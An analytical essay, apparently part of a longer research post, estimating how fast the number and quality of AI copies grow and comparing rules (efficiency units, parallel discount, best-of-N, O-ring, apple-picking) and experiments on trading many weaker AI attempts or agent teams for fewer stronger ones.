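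To check the eightfold growth without estimating hardware costs, we can multiply the growth in spending by the fall in price. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the largest cloud companies increase their capital spending by about 70 percent a year. If open-weight models of a given quality also get 4.6 times cheaper a year, the number of copies grows 1.7 × 4.6 = 7.8-fold. Capital spending is a crude stand-in for spending on running AI, but the result is close to eightfold.

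Other estimates vary much more. Gundlach and colleagues cite an earlier Epoch AI finding that token prices at fixed performance fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year. They attribute their own lower figures to counting all the tokens a model uses, covering a later period and including many more models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that published estimates of efficiency progress still differ by an order of magnitude.

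MacAskill and Moorhouse's broad conclusion still holds after the correction. A population that grows eightfold a year doubles every four months, far faster than the number of human researchers grows. Their long-range numbers change much more. If AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, they expect AI research effort to grow a hundred-billion-fold over a decade, which is a 10,000-fold increase in inference compute multiplied by a ten-million-fold increase in effective training compute. Taking the square root of the increase in effective training compute reduces the total to about thirty-million-fold.

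### How fast compute was growing in 2026

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents of AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled that year, and its data on chip production put average growth since 2022 at about 3.3-fold a year.

Epoch AI reports that quarterly additions of computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, during the surge that followed ChatGPT. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure for compute has therefore held up better than their figure for running efficiency.

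Improvements in memory make the growth look faster. Epoch AI estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce with a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, and the index for running agents rose 4.6-fold in its latest year. Multiplying either number by 3.22 would again risk double counting, because Gundlach and colleagues removed only a general estimate of the effect of cheaper hardware, and their figure may still include some of the benefit of faster memory.

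Computing power is growing faster at the leading companies than in the world as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold in the two years to December 2025, or roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, and with running efficiency improving 3.22-fold a year, OpenAI could run 13 times as many copies of fixed quality each year, provided the share of its chips used to run models stays the same. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is also growing fourfold a year.

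Companies can't outgrow the chip industry indefinitely. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 percent of the world's AI compute, and their compute quadruples every year while the world total triples. Epoch AI calculates that they would have about 80 percent of the world total within five years. After that, fourfold growth would require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

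The chip shortage is also making token prices a worse guide to the number of copies. Hourly chip rents rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, which raised the cost of each token but not the number of copies a chip can run. Price data from 2026 may therefore understate how much more efficient the models have become.

### Why points and multiples are hard to compare

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, is perhaps the most useful single measure of best-system quality. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. It went from 137 for OpenAI's o1-mini that month to 162 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. An undated dashboard by Globaia, which uses Epoch AI's data, lists a best score of 174. That would be ahead of the trend, but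 the dashboard also gives GPT-4's original version 122 points instead of 126, so the two sets of scores may not be on the same scale.

The 9 percent rise in quality, from 162 to 176, can't be meaningfully compared with the eightfold annual growth in copies, because the quality index has an arbitrary scale. Epoch AI gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, a difference of 15 percent, but it could have chosen 30 and 50, a difference of 67 percent. As with degrees Celsius, one gap between scores can be twice as large as another, but a score of 160 isn't twice as good as a score of 80.

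Measured differently, quality seems to grow about as fast as the number of copies. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Tadepalli reports that the time horizon of the best models has doubled every four to seven months, or grown 3.3-fold to 8-fold a year. Researchers at Epoch AI take the logarithm of the time horizon before looking for trends, because this turns the exponential curve into a roughly straight line. Neither the time horizon nor its logarithm measures how much more a better model's work is worth.

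Expressing total AI labor as a multiple requires an exchange rate between the quality of a system and the number of copies, and market prices give a rough one. In spring 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 was about 8 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5, or roughly seven months of frontier progress. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.5's output tokens cost 7.5 times as much. It also guesses that half of OpenAI's price was gross margin and that Kimi sold close to cost, so GPT-5.5 was probably closer to four times as expensive to run. Customers bought both, presumably because the extra 8 points were worth the higher price for some jobs but not others.

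### Copies and quality over three years

Suppose a company has enough chips to run 1 million copies of the best model, which scores 162. Each year, inference compute grows 2.5-fold, the efficiency of running a model of fixed quality grows 3.22-fold, and the best score rises by 14 points. The number of copies of the newest model the company can run then depends on how much compute each copy needs. The table includes one case where that amount stays constant and one where it triples every year.

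| | Start | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies at the starting quality | 1 million | 8 million | 65 million | 520 million |
| Copies of the newest model, constant computation per copy | 1 million | 2.5 million | 6.3 million | 16 million |
| Copies of the newest model, computation per copy triples yearly | 1 million | 830,000 | 690,000 | 580,000 |
| Best score on the index | 162 | 176 | 190 | 204 |

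The copies in each row would use all the company's chips, so it has to choose between the rows. After three years, it could run 520 million copies of a model as good as the one it started with, or between 580,000 and 16 million copies of a model that scores 42 points higher. That improvement is about the same as the 43-point gap between Claude 2, which Anthropic released in July 2023, and Claude Fable 5.

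The tripling is at the low end of the range from Gundlach and colleagues, who estimate that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, mainly because newer models are larger and reason for longer. When a model reasons for longer, each copy finishes fewer tasks, which reduces total labor just as running fewer copies would. The estimate comes from only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, in a period when companies were switching to models that reason at length. Costs may rise more slowly now that the switch is over.

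The rates differ so much because ten times as much inference compute can run ten times as many copies, while benchmark scores rise roughly with the logarithm of computation. Each tenfold increase in computation adds about the same amount to the score, at least until the model has nearly mastered the test. A steady rise in quality therefore takes an exponential rise in computation, some of which is needed every time the model runs.

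Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much progress depends on this extra spending. On GPQA Diamond, performance improved only about half as fast when they held the cost of running the benchmark fixed. The effect was much smaller on the mathematics and software benchmarks, possibly because those skills benefited more from extra training, which doesn't directly raise running costs. The GPQA result comes from models across the whole range of prices, and holding cost fixed made no difference when they looked only at the seven record-setting models.

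### The first expert-level copies may be scarce

The chips that trained a model can normally run a huge number of copies of it, but Greenblatt argues in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* that this may not hold for the first systems that match top human experts. If longer reasoning improves a model's answers substantially but inefficiently, the first AI to match a top expert will need a great deal of computation to do so, and its developer will have enough chips to run only a few copies at that level.

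Greenblatt illustrates this with a rough calculation. OpenAI was spending about $5 billion a year on compute, or $570,000 an hour. If spending triples every year, it reaches about $15 million an hour after three years. Suppose an expert costs $300 an hour and the first AI of equal ability costs ten times as much. The company can afford 5,000 of them at once. They work around the clock, about four times as many hours as a person, so they do the work of 20,000 experts. Earlier estimates, based on the computation used for training, were in the tens or hundreds of millions.

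Greenblatt's assumption that spending would triple each year has been fairly accurate so far. At that rate, $5 billion would grow to $45 billion in two years, and OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. The tenfold cost is a guess that nobody can check until such a system exists.

Companies have paid very high prices to reach a new level of performance before. Gundlach and colleagues note that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run a version of its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles. Ordinary frontier models were much cheaper in 2026. GPT-5.5 cost $30 per million output tokens that spring. If it used as many tokens as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks, work that takes a human an hour cost $3 to $30, compared with $3,000 in Greenblatt's example. This estimate leaves out the cost of input text, which can be large for agents, and covers only short software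 tasks, so it is weak evidence about AI that can replace top researchers. But it shows that frontier models were not scarce and costly for all skilled work.

How long the scarcity would last depends on how fast the number of expert-level workers grows. Greenblatt expected it to grow at least 20-fold a year, and possibly much faster if AI was accelerating AI research. Going from 20,000 workers to a million would take one year at 50-fold annual growth and almost two years at the eightfold rate calculated earlier.

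The faster rate may be more appropriate for a new level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that costs on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold for those in the lowest. Dividing 31 by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware, then multiplying by 2.5 to account for growing compute, gives growth of about 54-fold a year, close to Greenblatt's figure. But the 31-fold decline includes cuts in companies' profit margins, so the true growth is probably lower.

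In a reply to a comment, Greenblatt suggested that the scarcity might last three months or less. Going from 20,000 workers to a million in that time would be a 50-fold increase, so the estimate depends on AI greatly accelerating the research that makes it cheaper.

OpenAI's "Pro" models, which use more computation per answer than the standard versions, are a small-scale test of how long a lead from extra computation lasts. They set four of the eight record scores in Epoch AI's index between August 2025 and June 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3 points higher than GPT-5.5, which is between two and three months of progress at the usual rate. OpenAI's other models caught up quickly. GPT-5.3 Codex passed GPT-5.2 Pro after eight weeks, and GPT-5.5 matched GPT-5.4 Pro after seven. The extra computation gave a lead of only a couple of months in each case, though the margins of error overlap and none of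 these models could replace a top researcher.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that if the scarcity lasted only three months, the strategic outcome would be much the same as if expert-level AI had been abundant from the start. Greenblatt disagreed, because the best systems would also have improved by then. When a company can run a million expert-level AI workers cheaply, it might also be able to run far fewer, substantially superhuman ones for what the first expert-level workers had cost.

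## When many weaker minds can replace a better one

A company choosing between a million expert-level AI workers and a few thousand better ones has to know how the work of many minds adds up. Under the formula copies × speed × quality, a mind twice as good is worth exactly two minds. Economists and computer scientists use several other rules, and the results differ enormously when the number of copies is large. Depending on the rule, a hundred times as many copies might do a hundred times as much work, ten times as much, or no more than the original copies did.

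### Efficiency units

Economists call the simplest rule *efficiency units*. Each worker counts as some number of standard workers, and total labor is the sum. By this rule, 1,000 workers of quality 1 provide the same labor as 400 workers of quality 2.5. If every copy of an AI model has the same speed and quality, the sum is copies × speed × quality.

For some work, several weaker workers can roughly replace a better one. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) cites a study of early twentieth-century cotton mills in which one New England worker did the work of 1.5 British workers, 2.3 German workers or almost 6 Greek workers. A mill owner could get about the same amount of cloth from one New England worker or six Greek workers, because each worker's cloth adds to the total.

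Efficiency units are convenient because they reduce everything to one number, so analysts can add human and AI labor, compare a cheap model with an expensive one, and express every improvement as a growth rate. The 25-fold annual growth in AI research effort in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* depends on this kind of addition. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that research effort rises in line with the number of AI researchers, an assumption they call reasonable but open to disagreement in a footnote.

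The rule also implies that enough workers of any quality above zero can replace anyone. If a mathematics student is worth a thousandth of a great mathematician, a thousand students can do whatever the great mathematician does. That may be true of grading exams, but it is probably false of proving a hard theorem.

### The parallel discount

A common alternative in models of research is to count extra workers for less:

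research output = speed × copies^λ

The exponent λ, the *parallel discount*, is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.75, a hundred times as many copies produce about 32 times as much research. With λ = 0.5, they produce 10 times as much. Speed has no exponent because people who all think and act ten times as fast do ten years of the same research in one year, while ten times as many people at normal speed still have only one year to work in.

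Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, include an exponent of this kind in an equation for AI progress and call it a parallelization penalty. Their equation also uses efficiency units. It adds AI copies to human researchers one for one, combines this labor with the computing power available for experiments, and applies λ to the result.

The value of λ affects how a company should use its chips. In Dean's example, the choice was between 440,000 slow copies and 1,000 copies that were each 30 times as fast. Without a discount, the slow copies do almost 15 times as much work as the fast ones. With λ = 0.75 they do about 3 times as much, and with λ = 0.5 the fast copies do about 40 percent more. The two options do the same amount of work when λ is about 0.56, so even a rough estimate of λ could be enough to choose between them.

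One reason for the discount is duplication. Researchers who don't know what their colleagues are doing sometimes make the same discovery twice, and copies of one AI model may be especially prone to this because they have the same knowledge and habits. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two AI agents that started from the same program, chose the same next step and submitted nearly identical changes two minutes apart. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three automated laboratories working in parallel reached higher accuracy sooner than a single laboratory did, but at three times the cost. A company can reduce duplication if someone thinks of a different approach for each copy to try.

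Another reason is coordination. A team of 10 has 45 pairs of people who might need to talk, and a team of 100 has 4,950. If every pair talks for five minutes a week, each member of a team of 100 spends more than eight hours a week talking, and each member of a team of 1,000 would spend 83. Real organizations avoid this with managers and written reports, which have drawbacks of their own. AI copies can send one another text almost instantly, but each copy still needs computation to read it.

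The remaining reason is that some steps can't begin until others have finished. Computer scientists describe the effect with Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of a job can be divided among *N* workers and the rest has to happen in sequence, then

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *N*)

Suppose 90 percent of a project can be divided. Ten workers finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred workers finish it 9.2 times as fast, and no number of workers can finish it more than 10 times as fast.

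Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that research is limited in this way because routine work must wait for new ideas, which come one after another. Liang thinks this helps explain why Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to compress a century of biology into 5 to 10 years rather than 5 to 10 months. In Liang's model, the new ideas come from people. If they came from AI instead, running it faster would shorten the wait, but running more copies would help much less.

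Amdahl's law also suggests that λ isn't constant. In the example above, the effective λ is 0.72 when going from 1 to 10 workers and 0.24 when going from 10 to 100. An estimate of λ based on human research fields, which grow by a few percent a year, may therefore be much too high for a sudden hundredfold increase in copies.

However, a company doesn't have to put all its copies on one project. It can start a hundred projects instead, a possibility Liang discusses as Gustafson's law. The discount should be mild while there are plenty of separate problems worth solving, and severe when everyone is waiting for the same result.

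### Best of many attempts

For some work, only the best result counts. A drug company that needs one good molecule doesn't care about the average quality of the candidates it rejects. If the quality of attempts follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), we can calculate how many standard deviations above the mean the best of *N* attempts will be on average. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a reference page on Gwern.net, compares methods for doing this.

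| Attempts | Expected best, in standard deviations above the average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |
| 10 billion | 6.4 |

As the number of attempts *N* grows, the best attempt keeps improving, but more and more slowly. Its expected value can't exceed √(2 ln *N*), where ln is the natural logarithm, and this limit rises by only about 40 percent when *N* goes from a thousand to a million.

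The same arithmetic gives the number of attempts a weaker mind needs to match a single average attempt by a better one. If the better mind's average is one standard deviation higher, the weaker mind needs about 4 attempts. It needs about 27 for a lead of two standard deviations, 450 for three, 19,000 for four and 2 million for five. A few copies can therefore make up for a small gap in quality, but each further standard deviation requires a larger increase in copies than the last. If the number of copies grows eightfold a year, the increase from 19,000 to 2 million takes a little over two years. If the better mind makes as many attempts as the weaker one, it regains its full lead.

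These results assume a bell curve. The value of ideas may be much more unequal, with a few worth far more than the rest. This is often modeled with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. In Gwern.net's simulation of a standard lognormal, the best of 10,000 draws averages about 50, or 30 times the average draw. If the value of ideas is distributed this way, making many attempts is much more attractive than it is under a bell curve.

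The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, but copies of one model share its blind spots, so they tend to fail on the same problems. If three quarters of the variance in quality comes from factors that all the copies share, the spread between their attempts is half as wide as the calculation assumes. The best of 1,000 attempts is then 1.6 standard deviations above the average instead of 3.2.

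Somebody must also recognize the best attempt. Suppose a judge's scores correlate with true quality at 0.5. The attempt that the judge ranks highest out of 1,000 will on average be 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, about the same as a perfect judge's pick from 12 attempts.

Picking the single best attempt is harder still. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* finds that with 100 attempts, a judge's scores must have a correlation of about 0.91 with true quality to pick the best one half the time. With a million attempts, even a judge with a correlation of 0.95 would almost never pick the best. The judge's choice still gets better on average as the number of attempts rises, so missing the best attempt matters most when no other is good enough. Large numbers of copies are unusually useful in mathematics because a computer can check a formal proof with near certainty. No comparable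 test exists for a business strategy, or for whether a line of research will prove useful in five years.

A 1999 chess game illustrates the problem of judgment. Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player in the world, beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on each move after four world-class players made suggestions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites the game as an example of greater ability being equivalent to a vast increase in numbers. It was only one game, and voting is probably not the best way to combine so many people's knowledge. But a brilliant suggestion could help Kasparov's opponents only if most voters recognized it as better than the others.

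### Superstars and long chains of tasks

Several mediocre workers may not be able to replace one excellent worker. In his 1981 article *The Economics of Superstars*, the economist Sherwin Rosen tried to explain why a few performers earn so much more than others who are almost as good. He argued that this is partly because people consider lesser talent a poor substitute for greater talent. Several mediocre concerts don't add up to one outstanding concert, and patients will pay well over 10 percent more for a surgeon who is 10 percent more successful.

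Recordings and broadcasts also let one singer perform for millions of people with little extra effort. Most listeners can therefore hear the best singer, so a small difference in talent becomes a huge difference in income.

AI models are like recordings in this respect, because a company can copy its best model for every customer. But each copy costs money to run, so some customers still choose a cheaper, weaker model.

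Kremer studied a different reason why numbers can't replace quality. The space shuttle *Challenger* had thousands of components, and it exploded because one kind, the rubber seals called O-rings, failed in cold weather. In Kremer's model, a product requires *n* tasks, and each worker's skill *q* is the share of the product's value that survives that worker's task on average. A *q* of 0.95 could mean a 5 percent chance of ruining the product completely. If we leave out machinery and other capital, the expected value of the product is

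value = maximum value × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *qₙ*

When a task has many steps that must all succeed, small differences in skill have large effects because the success rates multiply. If each of 100 steps succeeds 95 percent of the time, the whole chain succeeds 0.6 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, the chain succeeds 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent, about 90 percent. A worker who succeeds at 99 percent of steps instead of 95 percent is 4 percent better at each step but completes about 62 times as many chains.

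Kremer assumes that a firm can't replace one good chef or advertising copywriter with two mediocre ones. This assumption applies within a single chain of steps, but a firm can run as many separate chains as it likes. If 62 weaker AI workers each attempted the whole 100-step job, they would together complete about as many jobs as one better worker. That may be acceptable if failures do little harm and are easy to spot. With 1,000 steps, matching one better worker would take about 10¹⁸ weaker ones, far more than anyone could realistically run.

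Weaker copies can do much better if they can catch mistakes in each step before starting the next. Suppose two copies, each 95 percent reliable, attempt every step, their errors are independent, and a reliable test picks out the correct answer when there is one. A step then fails only if both copies fail, which happens 0.25 percent of the time, so the chain of 100 steps succeeds 78 percent of the time. Without a test, three copies could take a majority vote. If every wrong answer is the same, so that two mistaken copies outvote a correct one, the chain succeeds about 48 percent of the time. Both results are far above the original 0.6 percent and take two or three times the labor, plus the labor of any testing.

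In one variant of Kremer's model, workers can discard defective items between stages. Kremer finds that the most skilled workers should then do the last stages, because a mistake there destroys more of the work already done. His example is Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before Rembrandt painted the face and hands. An AI company might similarly use many copies of a cheaper model for early drafts and its best model for final decisions. The copies would replace some of the best model's labor but not all.

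### Gains that weaker agents can't reach

Under the parallel discount, more copies always help at least a little. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, by METR researchers Cunningham and Shetty (2026), describes work where extra copies stop helping. It compares an AI agent improving a program to a robot picking apples. The robot works quickly and cheaply but can reach only the lower branches, while a person can reach the whole tree.

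Let *s* be the share of apples within the agents' reach. Let *A* be the money spent on agents multiplied by the rate at which they find apples, and *P* the same product for people. The share of apples left on the tree is

apples remaining = *s* × e^−(*A* + *P*) + (1 − *s*) × e^−*P*

The first term represents the low apples, which both people and AI can find, and the second represents the high apples, which only people can find. The exponentials mean that each further unit of effort finds the same fraction of what is left. Cunningham and Shetty write *s* as λ, but their λ is unrelated to the parallel discount.

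Suppose the agents can find 60 percent of the possible gains and, for the same money, find gains ten times as fast as people do. One unit of spending is the amount people working alone would need to find 63 percent of the possible gains.

| Spending | Gains found by agents alone | Gains found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 52% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 39% |
| 1 | 60% | 63% |
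| 2 | 60% | 86% |

The agents are far ahead at first, but they have found almost everything they can reach by the time spending reaches 0.5. A thousand times as many agents would still find only 60 percent. Beyond 0.5, only an increase in quality helps. If a better model raised *s* to 0.8, agents could find 80 percent.

Cunningham and Shetty conclude that one agent can be as good as one human, but "two agents are not as good as two humans". In this example, agents and people have each found 60 percent of the gains after spending about 0.92 units. If both budgets then double, people reach 84 percent and agents stay at 60 percent. A test that stopped at 0.92 units would make the agents look like full replacements for people. In one passage, Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that agents in March 2026 could add a week of professional work to a well-optimized program, and in another they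 estimate about a month. Under either estimate, running the agents a second time would not double the gain.

The cheapest plan is to pay for agents first and then for people. Here the company should switch after spending 0.26 units on agents, which by then have found 93 percent of the gains within their reach and saved about 0.81 units of spending on people. Further spending on people reduces the remaining gains at the same rate as it would have without the agents, so the agents produce a one-time jump, not a lasting acceleration. A more capable model would produce another jump.

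Cunningham and Shetty list several ways reality may differ from the model. They assume that people search at random, whereas real researchers can focus on problems that agents can't solve. They count only the work agents do alone, not the help AI gives human researchers. Human discoveries may also create new, easier problems for agents, and computing power, as well as thinking, may limit experiments. They expect progress to look smoother than a series of jumps, partly because companies release new AI models so often.

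Perhaps the most important assumption is that there is a sharp limit on what agents can reach. Suppose instead that agents could make the hardest gains, but at a hundredth of the rate people do for the same money. They would keep making progress, and would match people even on these gains if the cost of agents fell a hundredfold. If the number of copies grows eightfold a year, a hundredfold increase takes a little over two years. A test might not be able to distinguish such a low rate from zero, but if the rate were zero, no number of copies would match people on these gains.

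The limit could also move as agents work. In another version of Cunningham and Shetty's model, the agents improve AI itself, so each gain increases the reach of the next generation. More labor then improves quality, and the process can sustain itself if enough undiscovered gains lie just above the agents' current reach.

### Which tasks fit which rule

| Rule | Kind of task it fits | Effect of 100 times as many copies |
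|---|---|---|
| Efficiency units | Separate, routine jobs, such as translating a large archive | 100 times as much work |
| Parallel discount | A research field with many open questions and shared findings | 10 to 32 times as much research, for λ from 0.5 to 0.75 |
| Best of N | A search where one success is enough and easy to recognize, such as a formal proof | A best attempt about 2.5 standard deviations above the average |
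| O-ring | Long work that one unnoticed mistake can ruin, such as designing a spacecraft | More finished products, but none more reliable |
| Apple-picking | Improving something that earlier agents have already worked on | Almost nothing until a better model arrives |

Large projects usually combine several of these. To develop a new AI model, a company might have thousands of AI copies test small changes, then combine the most promising ones in one expensive training run that a single overlooked error could ruin. Extra copies would help a great deal with the tests but much less with the final run.

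A task can also change categories when someone invents a better way to check the work. A long computer program is an O-ring task if nobody notices a mistake until the end. If each part has good automatic tests, copies of a weaker system can try it many times and keep the version that works.

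## What AI experiments show about trading copies for quality

Since 2021, researchers have tested how much extra computation, or how many extra attempts, a weaker AI system needs to match a stronger one. Five attempts were enough on some tasks, while ten thousand achieved nothing on others.

### Longer search in place of more training

One of the cleanest measurements comes from Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes and saved 2,800 snapshots from different stages of training. The networks examine possible continuations before each move, so Jones could make a snapshot stronger without training it further, by letting it search more positions.

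Jones rated the snapshots by having each pair play 1,024 games. Jones then varied the search from 1 position to 512 and looked for combinations of training and search that reached the same rating on a 9 × 9 board. A snapshot with a tenth as much training needed about 15 times as much search on every move to play equally well. The trade has limits, because each snapshot's strength leveled off as its search grew.

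Jones also found that a player with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two thirds of the games. The win rate is the same if each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins. Jones says this may be a coincidence, but it suggests that a stronger Hex player may be much like a weaker one that gets more tries. Hex is a favorable case because the rules determine who has won and the network can score every position it considers.

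### Many attempts at the same problem

A language model's output is partly random, so it can make many different attempts at one problem. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a cheap open-weight model, 300 real problems from software projects with tests that could check solutions automatically. The model solved 15.9 percent of the problems with one attempt each and 56 percent with 250 attempts each. The best system at the time, which used stronger models, solved 43 percent with one attempt each.

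They also compared costs with the same agent software for every model:

| Model | Attempts per problem | Problems solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

Here the weaker model was clearly better value, but it might not be at every budget, because the stronger models would also have solved more problems with extra attempts.

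The gains came slowly after the first few attempts. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reanalyzed the same data, excluding problems whose tests gave inconsistent results, and found that the share of problems left unsolved falls roughly as the number of attempts to the power −0.12. Ten times as many attempts reduce the unsolved share by about a quarter, and halving it takes over 300 times as many. If the number of copies grows eightfold a year, an increase that large takes almost three years.

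Brown and colleagues found that, within families of similar models, a weaker model needed a roughly constant multiple of a better model's attempts to solve the same share of problems. When they plotted the share of problems solved against the logarithm of the number of attempts, the curves had similar shapes, but the weaker models' curves lay further to the right. The multiple varied by task. The version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters can make roughly nine attempts with the computation the 70-billion version uses for one. Given equal computation, the small model found correct answers to more problems on three sets of mathematics questions, but the large one almost always did better on competitive programming.

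Extra attempts sometimes did not help at all. On the programming problems, the Pythia models solved none even with 10,000 attempts. They had probably seen less code in training than Gemma-2B, a small model that solved 0.02 percent with one attempt and 7.1 percent with 10,000.

These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt is right, which is useful only if someone can identify the right one. Brown and colleagues had the small Llama model answer mathematics questions, then picked an answer by majority vote or with another model trained to score answers. Increasing the number of attempts a hundredfold, from 100 to 10,000, raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. The share for which the best selection method picked a correct answer rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

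Even a fairly good checker can be inadequate if correct answers are rare. If 1 percent of attempts are correct, and the checker accepts every correct attempt and 2 percent of wrong ones, only about a third of the accepted attempts are correct. Making more attempts doesn't improve that share. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) recommends measuring a checker's error rate again whenever the model that produces the answers changes, and warns that a majority vote of AI judges may not converge on the truth, however many judges there are.

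### Agents and people on research tasks

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, tests whether extra time helps AI agents as much as it helps people. It has seven tasks in AI research engineering, such as making a program run faster, and scores the quality of each solution. METR compared the agents with 61 human experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The longer budgets covered several separate attempts, and METR counted the best one, so both sides benefited from extra tries, but the experts gained more. Cunningham and Shetty see roughly this pattern as evidence for their apple-picking model, in which agents quickly find everything within their reach.

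Agents have since become able to make progress for much longer. Cunningham and Shetty describe a March 2026 experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which an agent spent two days improving the program that trains a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut training time by about 11 percent. Each trial took around five minutes on one chip. This is an almost ideal case for making many attempts, because a 3 percent success rate is acceptable when failures use little compute and are easy to recognize.

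People still made the larger improvements. In a public competition to train a similar model as fast as possible, a human-designed training method called Muon cut the time by 21 percent. Two changes contributed by AI systems saved about 1 percent each. Matching Muon would take around 20 such changes, if that many were left to find. Muon has also spread to much larger models, while the AI changes were standard programming tricks.

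### When teams of agents help

Copies can also work as a team, dividing up a job or criticizing one another's answers. Many studies report that teams do better than a single agent, but a team of five uses at least five times as much computation as one agent that answers once. A fairer comparison would give the single agent as much computation as the team.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies for this problem. The studies reported repeated-sampling results for 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten a single answer from one model. In 53 of these, the team had no advantage over repeated samples from one model.

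An experiment in the audit shows how this happens. Across 14 combinations of models and tests, a single agent was right 67.0 percent of the time. A majority vote of five agents' answers before they debated was right 74.7 percent of the time, and after the debate the same five agents were right 71.5 percent of the time. The debate used more computation and made the answers worse, but it looks like a benefit of teamwork if it is compared only with the single agent.

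Debate can do this because agents persuade one another of wrong answers as well as right ones. Let *a* be the chance that a wrong agent becomes right in one round, and *b* the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. If these chances stay constant, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that average accuracy moves toward

*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, this is 75 percent. A team that starts at 60 percent improves, while one that starts at 85 percent gets worse.

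Agents that persuade one another also stop contributing separate opinions. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested teams of 1 to 30 agents and calculated how many independent agents each team was equivalent to. If the answers of any two agents have correlation ρ, a team of *N* is equivalent to

*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ)

independent agents. At ρ = 0.5, thirty agents are equivalent to fewer than two. Thirty debating copies of one small model gave about as much variety as 1.2 independent agents on difficult multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on arithmetic problems. When each copy instead reviewed its own arithmetic, the team was equivalent to about six. Among the changes Bertalanič and Fortuna tried, only mixing different models raised the ceiling. They mostly used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the exact numbers may not apply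 to frontier models.

The broadest controlled study is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). It tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design, with up to four agents per team, and gave single agents more rounds of work to match the teams' computation. The table lists average success rates.

| Task | One agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
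|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| System administration | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Software engineering | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in a game | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Financial analysis divides well among agents. One can read the news while another reads company filings and a third studies operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings. In the planning game, a single agent could often make an object in three steps: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft. The teams had separate agents look up the recipe and check the materials, then used much of their budget on messages about those tasks.

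Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide, because their statistical model explains less than half of the variation in results, and teams barely helped with system administration even though single agents scored well below the threshold there. The worst design was usually one in which agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. Its poor results are evidence against using copies without checking their work, but they don't count against making repeated attempts and checking them with a good test.

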